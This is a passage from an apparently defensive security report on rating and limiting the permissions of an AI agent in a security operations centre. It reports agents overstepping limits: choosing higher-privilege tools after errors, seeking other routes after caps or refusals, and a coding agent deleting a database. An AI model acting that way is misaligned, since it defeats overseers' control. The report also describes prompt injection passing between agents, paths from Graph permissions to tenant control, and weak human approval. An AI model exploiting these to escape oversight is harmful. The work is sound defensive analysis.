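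Management expected to make up most of the lost sales later in the year. Stryker (2026) cut its forecast for full-year sales growth on 29 October, but finanzen.at's *Stryker* (2026) reports that management attributed the cut to slower growth in hip and knee operations. The lower forecast is therefore weak evidence of the attack's lasting cost.

Stryker's three weeks suggest that the invented company may need more than five days to rebuild 4,000 workstations. The comparison is rough because making medical equipment is different from office work, but the company uses 15 working days as its high estimate, a loss of 480,000 user-hours.

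The harm also reached people outside Stryker. Its sales staff had to take some orders by hand, and some operations that needed patient-specific implants were rescheduled because of shipping delays. A company with customers like these would have to include harm to them in its estimate. User-hours are a poor measure of a postponed operation, and a hospital supplier might reasonably treat any such delay as level 4.

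### Outages caused by SOC agents

None of these incidents involved an AI agent working in a SOC, and it is unclear whether such an agent has caused a serious outage. Security Boulevard's story of the disabled account is hypothetical, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was a coding assistant.

The lack of a well-documented case is only weak evidence that SOC agents are safe. Few organisations let AI act alone in security work, as the 7% figure in Bromiley's survey suggests, and a company that locks out its own staff has little reason to publicise it. The cases here show that people cause outages with the same kinds of action that agents could take. In February, one wrong choice by a Cloudflare employee caused an outage. An agent could repeat the same kind of mistake hundreds of times before anyone traced the cause.

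### The ratings

Four permissions get a 1. Reading alerts (permission 1) doesn't interrupt anyone's work. Very heavy log searches (permission 2) could slow the SIEM down, but even if 20 analysts lost half a day, that would be 80 user-hours. Closing alerts (permission 4) and adding exclusions (permission 7) don't stop anyone from working either. They may help an intruder cause an outage later, but the company has already counted that damage under integrity.

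Purging mail (permission 3) gets a 3. New messages would still arrive, so people could keep working. If each of the 5,000 account holders lost up to an hour and a half before administrators restored the missing mail, the company would lose up to 7,500 user-hours. Mail that nobody can restore already counts under integrity as a permanent loss.

The harm from permission 6, running commands, again has no fixed limit, since a command can shut down a server or delete the files it needs to start. Besides blocking the sign-in page, the agent could use permission 8 to put a program that everyone uses on the list of known bad files. The EDR might then remove the program from each computer, and taking it off the list might not bring it back.

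Permission 12 lets the agent remove administrators' roles, which takes away the means of recovery much as disabling their accounts does. The agent can also use it to gain permission 11, so permission 12 gets the same estimate as a mass wipe.

| | Permission | Availability | Highest estimate (user-hours) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read alerts and device inventory | 1 | Under 100 | Interrupts nobody's work |
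| 2 | Search all logs | 1 | 80 | Heavy searches could slow the SIEM for analysts |
| 3 | Search and purge mail | 3 | 7,500 | People lose time until administrators restore their mail |
| 4 | Close or edit alerts | 1 | Under 100 | Interrupts nobody's work |
| 5 | Isolate and release devices | 4 | 15,000 | Isolating six domain controllers could stop most sign-ins |
| 6 | Run commands on devices | 4 | No fixed limit | Can shut down or damage any machine |
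| 7 | Add detection exclusions | 1 | Under 100 | Interrupts nobody's work |
| 8 | Block addresses, domains or files | 4 | 12,000 | One rule could block sign-in from every workstation |
| 9 | Disable and enable accounts | 4 | 55,000 | Could lock out the administrators who would restore everyone else |
| 10 | Revoke sessions and reset passwords | 4 | 11,500 | People who can't reset their own passwords wait for the help desk |
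| 11 | Wipe devices | 4 | 480,000 | Rebuilding every workstation could take three weeks |
| 12 | Assign roles or add credentials to applications | 4 | 480,000 | Can remove administrators' roles or give the agent permission 11 |

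## Permissions that become more harmful together or lead to wider access

The SOC has so far rated each permission as if it were the only one the agent had or could gain. These ratings need correcting because some permissions let the agent gain more powerful ones, and some pairs allow harm that neither permission allows alone.

### Permissions that lead to Global Administrator

Emilien Socchi, a security researcher, sorts Microsoft Graph's application permissions into tiers by the danger they pose to a tenant. The top tier, tier 0, contains the permissions with a known path to Global Administrator, the role that controls the whole tenant. A package in the PowerShell Gallery, a public library of scripts, includes a May 2025 copy of tier 0, which has 41 permissions. The package lists eight other permissions, for data such as mail, files and calendars, as tier 1.

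Socchi's entry for each permission gives the shortest known path and marks it as direct or indirect. AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All is indirect because an application must first use it to grant itself a more powerful permission. Microsoft normally allows only Global Administrators and Privileged Role Administrators to make such grants. User.ReadWrite.All is also indirect, though it looks less dangerous. It allows changes to details such as a person's department, which some companies use to fill groups automatically. Such a group may have rights over the company's cloud servers.

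A SOC would want some of the 41 permissions for its agent. User.EnableDisableAccount.All, the invented company's permission 9, is in tier 0 although it doesn't lead to the Global Administrator role. Socchi calls it "Global-Admin-like" because an attacker who also had a list of users could disable every account and demand a ransom. The company had already rated it 4 for availability for a similar reason. Another of the 41 can mark every account as compromised, which locks people out if the company's sign-in policies refuse compromised accounts.

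The company rates each row by the highest right it can reach. A Global Administrator can read, change or shut down almost anything in the tenant, so a permission with a path to that role gets a 4 in all three columns. A permission that is only "Global-Admin-like" gets a 4 for availability.

The intrusion at Microsoft that Appel simulated shows what a narrower rating would miss. The attackers used their access to read employees' mail, but according to SpecterOps' *Microsoft Breach* (2024), their permissions also gave them "complete, unmitigated control" of the corporate tenant. SpecterOps analysed the attack from outside, so this describes what the permissions allowed, which is what a worst-case rating needs, rather than what the attackers did.

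### Paths that depend on the company's set-up

Many paths exist only in some tenants, and researchers treat them differently. In *Managing Privileged Roles in Microsoft Entra ID*, Owens, Rowland and colleagues (2025) sort Entra's administrator roles, rather than Graph permissions, into tiers. A role goes in the top tier if it has a built-in path to full control, and one tier lower if the path depends on a common misconfiguration.

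Someone with the Intune Administrator role could take over the computers that other administrators work on. Owens and colleagues still put the role in the lower tier because they advise companies to keep the most privileged administrators' workstations out of Intune. Socchi puts a comparable Intune permission in tier 0 because its holder can run commands on a Global Administrator's computer. The right tier for a particular company depends on whether Intune manages those computers, which the SOC can check.

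Documentation can also overstate how powerful a permission is. SpecterOps' *Directory.ReadWrite.All Is Not As Powerful As You Might Think* reports tests of a permission that Microsoft's documentation compared to Global Administrator. In the tests, it was closer to Groups Administrator, a much weaker role. Socchi keeps it in tier 0 because control over groups can lead to wider access when a group has rights over cloud resources. That risk would not exist in a tenant without such groups.

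The company assumes a path is open until a test shows otherwise. It writes the condition in the row, such as "Open if Intune manages an administrator's computer", so the next reviewer knows what to check.

Maester can do part of this work by searching a tenant for applications that hold permissions on Socchi's list. A match isn't always a mistake, since Maester itself needs a tier-0 permission to check who can activate administrator roles, according to its page *Apps with high-risk permissions having an indirect path to Global Admin*. Its developers advise administrators to ask whether a lesser permission would be enough, and to be strict with applications from outside vendors.

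Maester's shortened copy of the list dates from March 2025 and has 27 permissions. Microsoft keeps adding new ones, so a permission's absence from either copy proves little. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) suggests watching the GitHub source of Microsoft's permissions reference, where new entries usually appear before they reach the published documentation.

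Socchi's list also covers only Graph and threats against the tenant. Neither copy of it includes the Intune permission for wiping devices, although a mass wipe is the most costly outage in the company's matrix. The SOC can therefore use the list to raise a rating but not to lower one.

### Links inside and outside the tenant

Links between accounts can also widen access. Quarkslab's *Auditing application permissions in Microsoft Entra ID* gives the example of a user with no administrative role who owns an application that is a Global Administrator. The user's account looks harmless in a review, but the user can do everything the application can. Groups create similar chains, since one group can belong to another that holds a powerful role.

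QAZPT, a free tool from Quarkslab, maps these links, works out what each account can reach and records where each inherited permission came from. It covers groups only in part and leaves out both rights over Azure servers and roles that people activate only when they need them, so a path may exist even if the tool finds none.

If the company buys its agent from a vendor, the agent's key may be in the vendor's own tenant, and an intruder there could use it to sign in to the tenant of every customer that has the agent. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) reports that nearly all the tenants it reviews contain outside applications, often with extensive permissions. Customers can't use Entra's Conditional Access policies to restrict where those applications sign in from. Keeping the key with the vendor makes misuse more likely but doesn't add to what the agent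 can do, so it doesn't change the ratings.

### Which ratings change

The reach rule applies only to permissions that can lead to new rights. For other permissions, such as closing alerts, the company still counts an intruder's damage only once.

Permission 2, searching all logs, changes most, because a stray password in the logs could belong to an administrator. Its integrity and availability ratings both rise from 1 to 4. The SOC can search its own logs for passwords and lower these ratings if it finds none, but it would have to repeat the search because new passwords can get into the logs at any time.

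Permission 3, searching and purging mail, rises from level 3 to level 4 for availability. Mailboxes receive password-reset links for services outside Entra, such as the one that hosts the company's shared files. An attacker who used one of these links to take over that service could stop 5,000 people from working for two hours, which is enough for level 4.

Permission 9's confidentiality score rises from 1 to 4 until a test shows whether the permission covers the 12 administrators. If it does, an intruder who knew a disabled administrator's password could regain access to everything that person could read.

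The SOC rates permission 12a, Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy, by the most powerful application the agent owns. The row gets a 4 for confidentiality and integrity if that application is the payroll connector, or a 1 if it posts the on-call rota. The agent can create new applications, but they have no permissions until an administrator approves some.

### Private data, hostile text and a way out

An agent that can see private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate with the outside can leak data to whoever wrote the text. If any one of the three is missing, the theft fails, because there is nothing to steal, nobody to steer the agent or no way to get the data out. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, borrows the phrase in his title from Simon Willison. He also describes the Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent should do at most two of these things:

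- process untrusted input
- access sensitive systems
- change things outside itself

Under a strict Rule of Two, a SOC agent, which can't avoid untrusted input, could search the logs or contain threats, but not both.

McKerchar, who writes for the security vendor Sophos, acknowledges that the best-known examples are research demonstrations. He cites a Google study of public web pages that found a 32% increase in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. The increase is evidence that attackers are trying the method, but not that they succeed against SOCs.

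Checking each call separately doesn't prevent an agent from stealing data through a series of permitted calls. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address, with permission for each step. They call this "permission laundering". Their remedy attaches a list of allowed destinations to each piece of data, and when the agent combines two pieces, the result may go only to destinations on both lists. The method works only for data movements that their software can detect.

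Permissions can combine to cause harm even without an attacker. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) treats the danger as sequences of approved calls that together do more than any policy was meant to allow.

Since every SOC agent reads hostile text, the company only has to look for pairs of permissions that together give an agent private data and a way to send it out. These pairs don't change the first ratings, which already assume that whatever the agent reads can leak, but they do affect the second ratings. Suppose the SOC blocks the agent's outbound connections and lowers permission 2's confidentiality rating from 4 to 2. If the agent also has permission 8 and can allow addresses as well as block them, it might reopen a route to an attacker's server. With permission 6, it could send the data out through somebody's computer. In either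 case the lower rating would be wrong, and the same applies to mail under permission 3.

### Exclusions and commands

The EDR monitors the commands an agent runs on a computer. McKerchar points out that the EDR treats an agent running an attacker's code like any other malicious program, so existing detection may catch it. An agent that also has permission 7 can set the EDR to skip the folder containing that code. Analysts may then miss the intrusion until the company next reviews its exclusions.

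Permissions 6 and 7 are both already rated 4 for integrity, so combining them can't raise the level. The SOC therefore compares pairs by how long each could keep the harm hidden, which it also recorded for single rows.

The agent doesn't need to hold both permissions at the same time, because an exclusion remains after the agent loses the permission used to create it. So the check should include every permission the agent has held at any point since exclusions were last reviewed.

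Permissions 5 and 7 pose a similar problem together, because an exclusion can keep the EDR from noticing an intruder on a released machine.

### Checking 66 pairs

The SOC has to check every pair, including those no workflow uses. Twelve permissions make 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2). At ten minutes a pair, checking them all would take 11 hours of meetings. A thirteenth permission would add 12 more pairs.

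Permission 12 can drop out at once, because an agent that can grant itself the other eleven permissions can already do whatever a pair could. That leaves 55 pairs. The SOC then groups the remaining permissions by effect, putting a permission in several groups if it has several effects:

- reading data: 1, 2, 3 and 6
- hiding activity: 3, 4, 7 and 8
- giving someone access: 5, 6, 9 and 10
- interrupting work: 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 and 11

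Four effects make ten questions. Six are about two different effects, and the other four ask about two permissions with the same effect.

| Effects together | Example | Why the pair is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and hiding | 2 and 4 | The agent can close alerts about its own unusual searches |
| Reading and giving access | 2 and 6 | Data from the logs can leave through a computer that the agent controls |
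| Reading and interrupting | 1 and 5 | The inventory shows which isolations would do the most damage |
| Hiding and giving access | 7 and 6 | An intruder can stay on a machine unseen |
| Hiding and interrupting | 4 and 11 | Closing the first alerts gives a mass wipe longer to run |
| Giving access and interrupting | 10 and 9 | An attacker could take over one administrator's account and disable the others |

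At the wipe rate the company assumed earlier, a ten-minute delay in the fifth row would allow enough extra wipes to reach level 4 on their own.

When two permissions have the same effect, their harms usually just add up, unless one prevents recovery from the other. For example, isolating the domain controllers is worse if the agent can also disable the accounts of the analysts who would release them.

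If the answer to a question about a combination of effects is yes, the SOC checks each pair of permissions behind it. There are 16 pairs for hiding and giving access. Grouping permissions by effect saves time mainly on combinations that turn out to be harmless, and it can miss a pair if somebody has left an effect off the list.

Rating pairs also misses harms that need three permissions, and twelve permissions make 220 possible sets of three. The SOC could rate all twelve together once, as if an attacker held the whole credential. That would show the worst harm an attacker could do with it, but not which permission to remove.

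### Several agents

A company could split the permissions between two agents, six each. This would separate 36 of the 66 pairs, but only if neither agent can steer the other. McKerchar describes how injected instructions can travel in the output one agent passes to another, or in a shared memory or database. If a triage agent writes tickets and a response agent reads them, an attacker who steers the triage agent may also reach the response agent's permissions. The SOC then has to rate pairs across both agents.

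*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a method for doing this across a whole company. Parisel argues that least privilege, giving each account only the permissions its task needs, isn't enough when agents can approve one another's requests or combine their permissions.

Parisel draws the company as a tree, with divisions as branches and resources such as a payment system as leaves. The distance between two actions depends on where their branches meet:

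distance = sensitivity × 1 / 2^(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the meeting point, starting from 0 at the top of the tree. Sensitivity runs from 1 to 2, depending on how much confidentiality and integrity matter for the two resources. With a sensitivity of 1.75, two resources whose branches meet only at the top are 0.875 apart. If they meet three levels down, they are about 0.014 apart. Parisel calls this distance the blast radius.

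He then maps which agents can influence which. An agent can influence another if it writes to something the other reads. If two agents can communicate directly, he assumes each can influence the other, because a reply can carry hidden instructions as easily as a request can. He keeps only the links that span at least a minimum distance, which the company sets. An agent's effective autonomy is its own actions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.

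A set of agents passes if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance.
- The company has explicitly allowed every link.
- No two agents could get around a control together.

The last condition fails if an agent writes the evidence that another agent uses to decide on its request. In a SOC, the triage agent might request an isolation and also write the case summary that a second agent reads before approving it.

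Parisel tried the method on one invented company with ten agents and 18 resources. He designed the example to include different kinds of problems, including two pairs of agents that could together get around an approval although each agent was within its own limit. The example shows that the method can describe such cases, but it doesn't show how many real problems the method would find or how many false alarms it would raise. None of the ten agents communicate directly, so the example doesn't test how the method handles direct communication.

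The method leaves out availability, so a SOC couldn't use it to rate a mass isolation. The distance also ignores what an action does, and Parisel notes that reading a resource and deleting it have a distance of zero. Adding an exclusion and running a command both work through the EDR, so if a SOC put the EDR in the tree as a single resource, they would also have a distance of zero, though the pair is among the most dangerous in the company's matrix. The method also leaves out time, so it can't represent an exclusion that stays in place after the SOC has withdrawn the permission.

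The company borrows only the test for influence. If one agent writes something another reads, or if either can call the other, the SOC treats them as a single agent and rates pairs drawn from all their permissions. The rule is cautious, and it will group many SOC agents together because they share a ticketing system.

### The revised matrix

Three rows have changed, and the last column lists the permissions that make each row worse.

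| | Permission | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Change | Worse with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read alerts and device inventory | 3 | 1 | 1 | None | 5 |
| 2 | Search all logs | 4 | 4 | 4 | Integrity and availability were 1 | 4, 6, 8 |
| 3 | Search and purge mail | 4 | 4 | 4 | Availability was 3 | 6, 8 |
| 4 | Close or edit alerts | 3 | 4 | 1 | None | 2, 11 |
| 5 | Isolate and release devices | 1 | 3 | 4 | None | 1, 7, 9 |
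| 6 | Run commands on devices | 4 | 4 | 4 | None | 2, 3, 7 |
| 7 | Add detection exclusions | 1 | 4 | 1 | None | 5, 6 |
| 8 | Block addresses, domains or files | 1 | 4 | 4 | None | 2, 3 |
| 9 | Disable and enable accounts | 4 | 4 | 4 | Confidentiality was 1 | 5, 10 |
| 10 | Revoke sessions and reset passwords | 4 | 4 | 4 | None | 9 |
| 11 | Wipe devices | 1 | 4 | 4 | None | 4 |
| 12 | Assign roles or add credentials to applications | 4 | 4 | 4 | None | Can grant itself the rest |

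## Deciding what to grant, what needs approval and what to withhold

Every row of the revised matrix has at least one rating of 3 or 4, so the company can't refuse every permission with a high rating. It needs a written rule for turning ratings into decisions before it starts making them.

### Four tests, applied in order

The company treats levels 3 and 4 as severe and levels 1 and 2 as tolerable. It counts a harm as reversible only if nobody suffers permanently and someone can undo the action before the damage spreads. For each permission, the SOC works down this list and stops at the first test that fits:

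1. Withhold the permission if it leads to control of the identity platform, or if its worst case is severe and irreversible.
2. Require a person's approval for each use if the worst case is severe but reversible.
3. Grant the permission with a cap if only the cap keeps the worst case tolerable.
4. Grant it freely otherwise.

A cap can be any limit that software outside the model enforces, such as which targets the agent may affect or where it may send data. Control of the identity platform has its own test because whoever gains it can give the agent every other permission and lock out the people who would stop it.

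The tests only work in this order if they use the second rating, which counts tested safeguards. On its first rating, isolating devices would always need approval because it is severe but reversible, and the SOC would never ask whether a cap was enough. A row with an untested cap needs approval until the cap passes its test.

Read permissions are harder to sort because a leak can't be undone. A SOC that withheld every permission that could cause irreversible harm would withhold even the alert queue. Requiring approval doesn't solve this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and notes that approving a reply before it goes out doesn't undo the sensitive read. The SOC has to narrow what the agent can see and where it can send that data until the permission's harm rating falls, or withhold the permission.

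*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar sequence based on reversibility and impact. Software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and a person decides on everything else. An unforeseen action therefore goes to a person, whereas the company's last test would grant it. To prevent this, the company withholds any permission the SOC hasn't rated, including new ones a vendor adds.

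*G8TED Framework* (Kapoor, 2025) proposes defaults for SOC automation that depend on the circumstances of each request. Actions that affect many targets or privileged accounts need approval, and the software refuses a request if somebody may have tampered with the agent's input. The second default would block everything a SOC agent tried to do. Kapoor's "shadow only" outcome, in which the software records what the agent would have done but does nothing, is more useful. A SOC can run a new permission this way for two weeks and count the approvals it would create. Kapoor is building a product that enforces his framework, so he has an interest in SOCs adopting it.

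### Five levels of autonomy

Zeltser's matrix uses five levels, which he adapted from those for self-driving cars.

| Level | Name | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Manual | A person does all the work |
| L1 | Advisory | The AI recommends and drafts, and a person performs every action |
| L2 | Supervised | The AI acts after a person approves each action |
| L3 | Conditional | The AI acts within set limits, and a person handles exceptions |
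| L4 | Independent | The AI acts alone, and a person reviews afterwards |

The company's four decisions correspond to these levels. Withholding a permission means L0 or L1, because an agent without the permission can still draft a request for a person to carry out. Requiring approval is L2, granting with a cap is L3 and granting freely is L4. Zeltser considers the step from L2 to L3 the biggest jump in authority, because L3 is the first level where the AI acts without approval for each action.

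His sample row for isolating devices, which uses invented values, starts at L2. An analyst approves each isolation, and the incident response lead approves isolating any server or any group of more than five workstations. After a quarter of accurate isolations, the agent may move to L3, where it could isolate up to five workstations per incident on its own, but only for high-confidence detections. Two false isolations in a quarter would keep it at L2 or send it back there.

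A clean record is evidence only about honest mistakes, so the company keeps Zeltser's quarter to check the agent's judgement but also requires the cap to withstand an attack.

### Attacking the cap

A limit per incident fails if an attacker can cause many incidents, which isn't hard. Suppose an attacker emails a well-known piece of malware to 200 employees and the EDR catches every copy. Each detection is high-confidence and opens an incident. An agent under the attacker's control could isolate five workstations per incident, or 1,000 in total. An agent with no cap would take ten minutes to isolate that many at Microsoft's rate limit. If the agent decides which alerts belong to which incident, the attacker doesn't need the emails.

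The company instead limits the agent to five workstations an hour, however many incidents are open. Suppose an attacker uses the full allowance from 9 a.m. and nobody intervenes until 5 p.m. The agent isolates 40 workstations. The first five users lose eight hours each and the last five lose one, so the total is

5 × (8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 180 user-hours

That is level 2, and any limit up to 27 an hour would also be level 2. The company needs far fewer isolations than that, since 1,000 a year is about three a day.

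Banks use limits like this. *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems*, issued in 2021 by the FFIEC, a council of US financial regulators, lists limits on the number of transactions per day among its example controls.

An hourly limit on isolations counts a receptionist's laptop and a domain controller equally. The company therefore lets the agent isolate only ordinary workstations under the limit and requires approval for servers. It also excludes the computers of administrators and SOC analysts, because five isolations could otherwise cut off everyone on shift who could stop the agent. Releasing a device doesn't count toward the limit and can give an intruder back control of it, so every release needs approval.

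An attacker could also use up the allowance by triggering five false isolations before starting the real attack. The software therefore sends the sixth request to an analyst, rather than refusing it, and pages the on-call lead. During a genuine outbreak, one analyst can approve a list of 50 infected machines at once.

### The case for approval

The strongest official support for requiring approval came after the Stryker attack, when CISA recommended that a second administrator approve device wipes and sensitive changes to applications, scripts, configurations and administrators' roles. American Banker's *Iran-linked cyberattack prompts Microsoft Intune warnings* linked this advice to banking rules, reporting that the FFIEC expects more than one privileged user to approve certain administrative changes and access to certain critical systems.

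The bank guidance is weaker because it doesn't require every bank to have two approvers. FFIEC lists dual control in an appendix of example practices and states that the guidance imposes no new regulatory requirements, though a bank's examiners may well ask about dual control.

A second approver protects against one stolen administrator account. It offers less protection against an attacker who controls the identity platform, because a Global Administrator could probably create or take over the second approver's account. This is another reason to withhold permissions that lead to that role, even if the agent would need approval to use them.

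Approval also sets a clear limit on what the agent can do alone. OpenAI calls this limit the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before an independent person or system has to make another decision. An agent that needs approval for each isolation has a maximum completed effect of zero isolations. If one approval covers a script with a list of 1,000 machines, a single click isolates all 1,000, so the approval request has to state the number of targets.

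### Evidence that people approve by habit

People get used to giving approval. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone is weak evidence that people aren't paying attention, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

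A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that Anthropic's human testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands (143 of 1,053), while an automatic classifier caught 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was replacing manual approval with the classifier. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so people seem to read a plan for a whole task more carefully than a request to run one command.

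*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over a similar period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality and don't claim to have proved the cause.

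People also approve actions that go beyond what they asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions exceeded its task, including reading bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40.3% of the excessive ones, though they may have been less careful because nothing real was at stake.

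Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw fewer requests but approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that reached them. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because participants who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests. Still, a SOC that writes "approval" in most rows of its matrix would postpone its decisions in the same way, and an analyst would have to make them when the requests arrived, perhaps at 3 a.m.

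Users sometimes can't judge an approval request because it contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was too uninformative. For example, a user asked to approve `python3 setup.py` can't tell from the command what the script will do.

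None of these people were SOC analysts, whose job is to be suspicious and who would be approving fewer, larger actions, so the exact rates may not carry over. But the company takes the decline in attention seriously and allows no more than 20 approval requests per analyst per shift, well below the 50 after which Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing. If a permission would exceed that limit in shadow mode, the SOC has to narrow it or find a cap.

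Each request shows the number of people affected and how long the action would take to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether someone could recover from an action and asking for extra confirmation if that would be difficult. The company also shows the original alert instead of the agent's summary, since attackers can manipulate summaries. If nobody answers a request, the software refuses it.

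A second approver helps most when both people pay attention. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous requests and judged independently, together they would catch about 25%. If each caught 59.6%, as Yan's participants did, they would catch about 84%. In practice, the second person may trust the first and add less. The company therefore requires two-person approval only for rare actions such as wipes, which its administrators carry out themselves.

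### When waiting does more harm than a mistake

Even a careful approver delays the response. Breakout time is the period between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the average for criminal intruders fell to 29 minutes in 2025, a 65% increase in speed that implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds. SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) adds that in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes. CrowdStrike sells products that respond quickly, and its figures describe the intrusions it saw, but a SOC that needs 15 minutes to answer a request will be too late for some of them.

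Suppose an alert appears on an ordinary workstation. Let p be the chance that it marks an intruder who would go on to disrupt a department, and let s be the chance that the intruder reaches another machine while the agent waits for approval. W is the cost of isolating the workstation wrongly, and L is the loss if the intruder spreads. Then

expected harm of isolating at once = (1 − p) × W

expected harm of waiting = p × s × L

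The company estimated W at 4 user-hours and L at 4,000. With a 15-minute wait and an average breakout time of 29 minutes, the company guesses that one intruder in three would spread before the approval, so s is 1/3. Waiting loses an average of about 1,333 user-hours for each such intruder. The two harms are equal when p is 4 ÷ 1,337, or about 0.3%. If more than one alert in about 330 marks an intruder of this kind, the agent should isolate the workstation at once.

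The result is different for a server that 1,000 people need. If a wrong isolation takes it away for two hours, W is 2,000 user-hours, and the agent should act alone only if p is above 60%. An intruder on a server could also do more damage, which would lower that threshold, so the company would need a separate estimate of L for its most important servers.

The calculation doesn't account for an attacker who steers the agent. With the hourly cap, that attacker could cause the loss of up to 180 user-hours in a day, less than a seventh of the expected loss from one slow approval during a real intrusion. Without the cap, the attacker could cause the loss of 15,000 user-hours, and the case for letting the agent act without approval would be much weaker.

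### Why an instruction can't replace withholding

A SOC might hope to grant an agent a dangerous permission and tell it to use that permission only as a last resort. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents use more powerful tools than they need. Their 544 simulated scenarios cover eight fields, including infrastructure, which includes security operations. In each scenario, the agent gets a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Two other models and human reviewers checked that any one of the six tools could complete the task.

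Each lower-privilege tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, the first time the agent calls it, and works after that. The higher-privilege tools work immediately. An agent fails the scenario if, within five turns, it uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones.

Six of the eleven models failed more than 30% of the scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In infrastructure tasks, the rates ranged from 7.1% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 64.3% for Qwen3-8B.

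Errors made choosing a higher-privilege tool more common. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35.

Ordinary safety training didn't reliably keep agents from choosing excessive privileges. Training one model to refuse harmful tasks cut its harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of choosing excessive privileges rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues also told agents to prefer lower privileges and to retry at the same level before moving up. This reduced the rate, but less so once tools began to fail. Training models specifically to prefer lower privileges worked better, though the best of the three trained models still failed 18.9% of scenarios.

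The test is somewhat hard on the agents. After two errors in a row, a person might reasonably try an administrator's tool if nobody had forbidden it, and newer models may behave better. The test also had no attacker, so it shows only what agents do on their own. Even so, this behavior undermines a matrix that relies on instructions, because tool failures are common in a SOC. For example, if a release command can't reach a laptop behind a VPN, an agent that can also run commands might try to change the laptop's network settings.

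An agent may treat a cap like a broken connection and look for another way to finish the task. If it gets an error after its fifth isolation, it may disable the user's account instead. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described an agent that carried on with another approach after several refusals. So for every cap and refusal, the SOC has to check which other permissions the agent could use to get the same result, rather than rely on instructions alone, which OpenAI calls "a weak defense".

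### Applying the rule to the twelve permissions

The company starts with the permissions it will withhold, because removing them can lower the ratings of others. Permission 12, assigning roles, leads directly to control of the identity platform. So does permission 6, because a command could run on a domain controller or an administrator's computer. An exclusion under permission 7 is easy to remove, but nobody can undo three months of an intruder's activity under it. Wiping devices, permission 11, destroys any files stored only on them.

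The company also withholds permission 3 because it can't take back leaked mail. The agent can still draft a search for a phishing message, and an analyst runs it and purges the copies. This is slower than letting the agent do it, so a SOC that handles hundreds of phishing reports a day might try to build a narrower tool.

Removing permissions 3 and 6 gives the agent fewer ways to send data out. The company also blocks the agent's outbound connections and has a separate program look up suspicious addresses on outside services. These measures lower the confidentiality rating of permission 1 to level 1. For permission 2, the company also limits searches to the logs that triage needs and masks passwords in them, leaving a confidentiality rating of level 2.

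Permission 4, closing alerts, is the hardest decision. Clearing false alarms is the main reason to have the agent, and requiring an analyst to approve each closure would defeat that purpose. The company lets the agent close only alerts that come from a short list of detection rules. A rule goes on the list if the SOC could tolerate switching it off, because the worst an attacker could do with this permission is close all the rule's alerts, which would have the same effect. The SOC keeps these rules on because the agent, when no attacker is steering it, will still pass on some of the real attacks they catch. An analyst decides on all other alerts after seeing the agent's recommendation.

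Permission 10 needs splitting into revoking sessions and resetting passwords. Signing everyone out would take about five minutes from each of 5,000 people, or roughly 420 user-hours, which is level 2. The company lets the agent revoke sessions for up to 20 accounts an hour, excluding administrators, because an attacker could use the agent to sign them out repeatedly while they tried to stop an attack. Only people can reset passwords, because resetting an administrator's password could lead to control of the identity platform.

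An hourly cap alone may not limit the harm from permission 9, disabling accounts, because one account may belong to a program that hundreds of people depend on. Until the SOC has a list of those accounts, it can't tell how much harm a cap of five would allow, so a person has to approve each request. The software in front of the agent also blocks any request that names an administrator or the emergency account. The SOC withholds the permission until that block has passed a test.

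Permission 8 needs approval too. The company lets the agent only add blocks, so it can't allow an attacker's server. A bad block could still stop sign-ins for about three hours, so the approver sees how many computers contacted the address in the past week. A separate list protects the company's sign-in page and the programs that everyone uses from being blocked.

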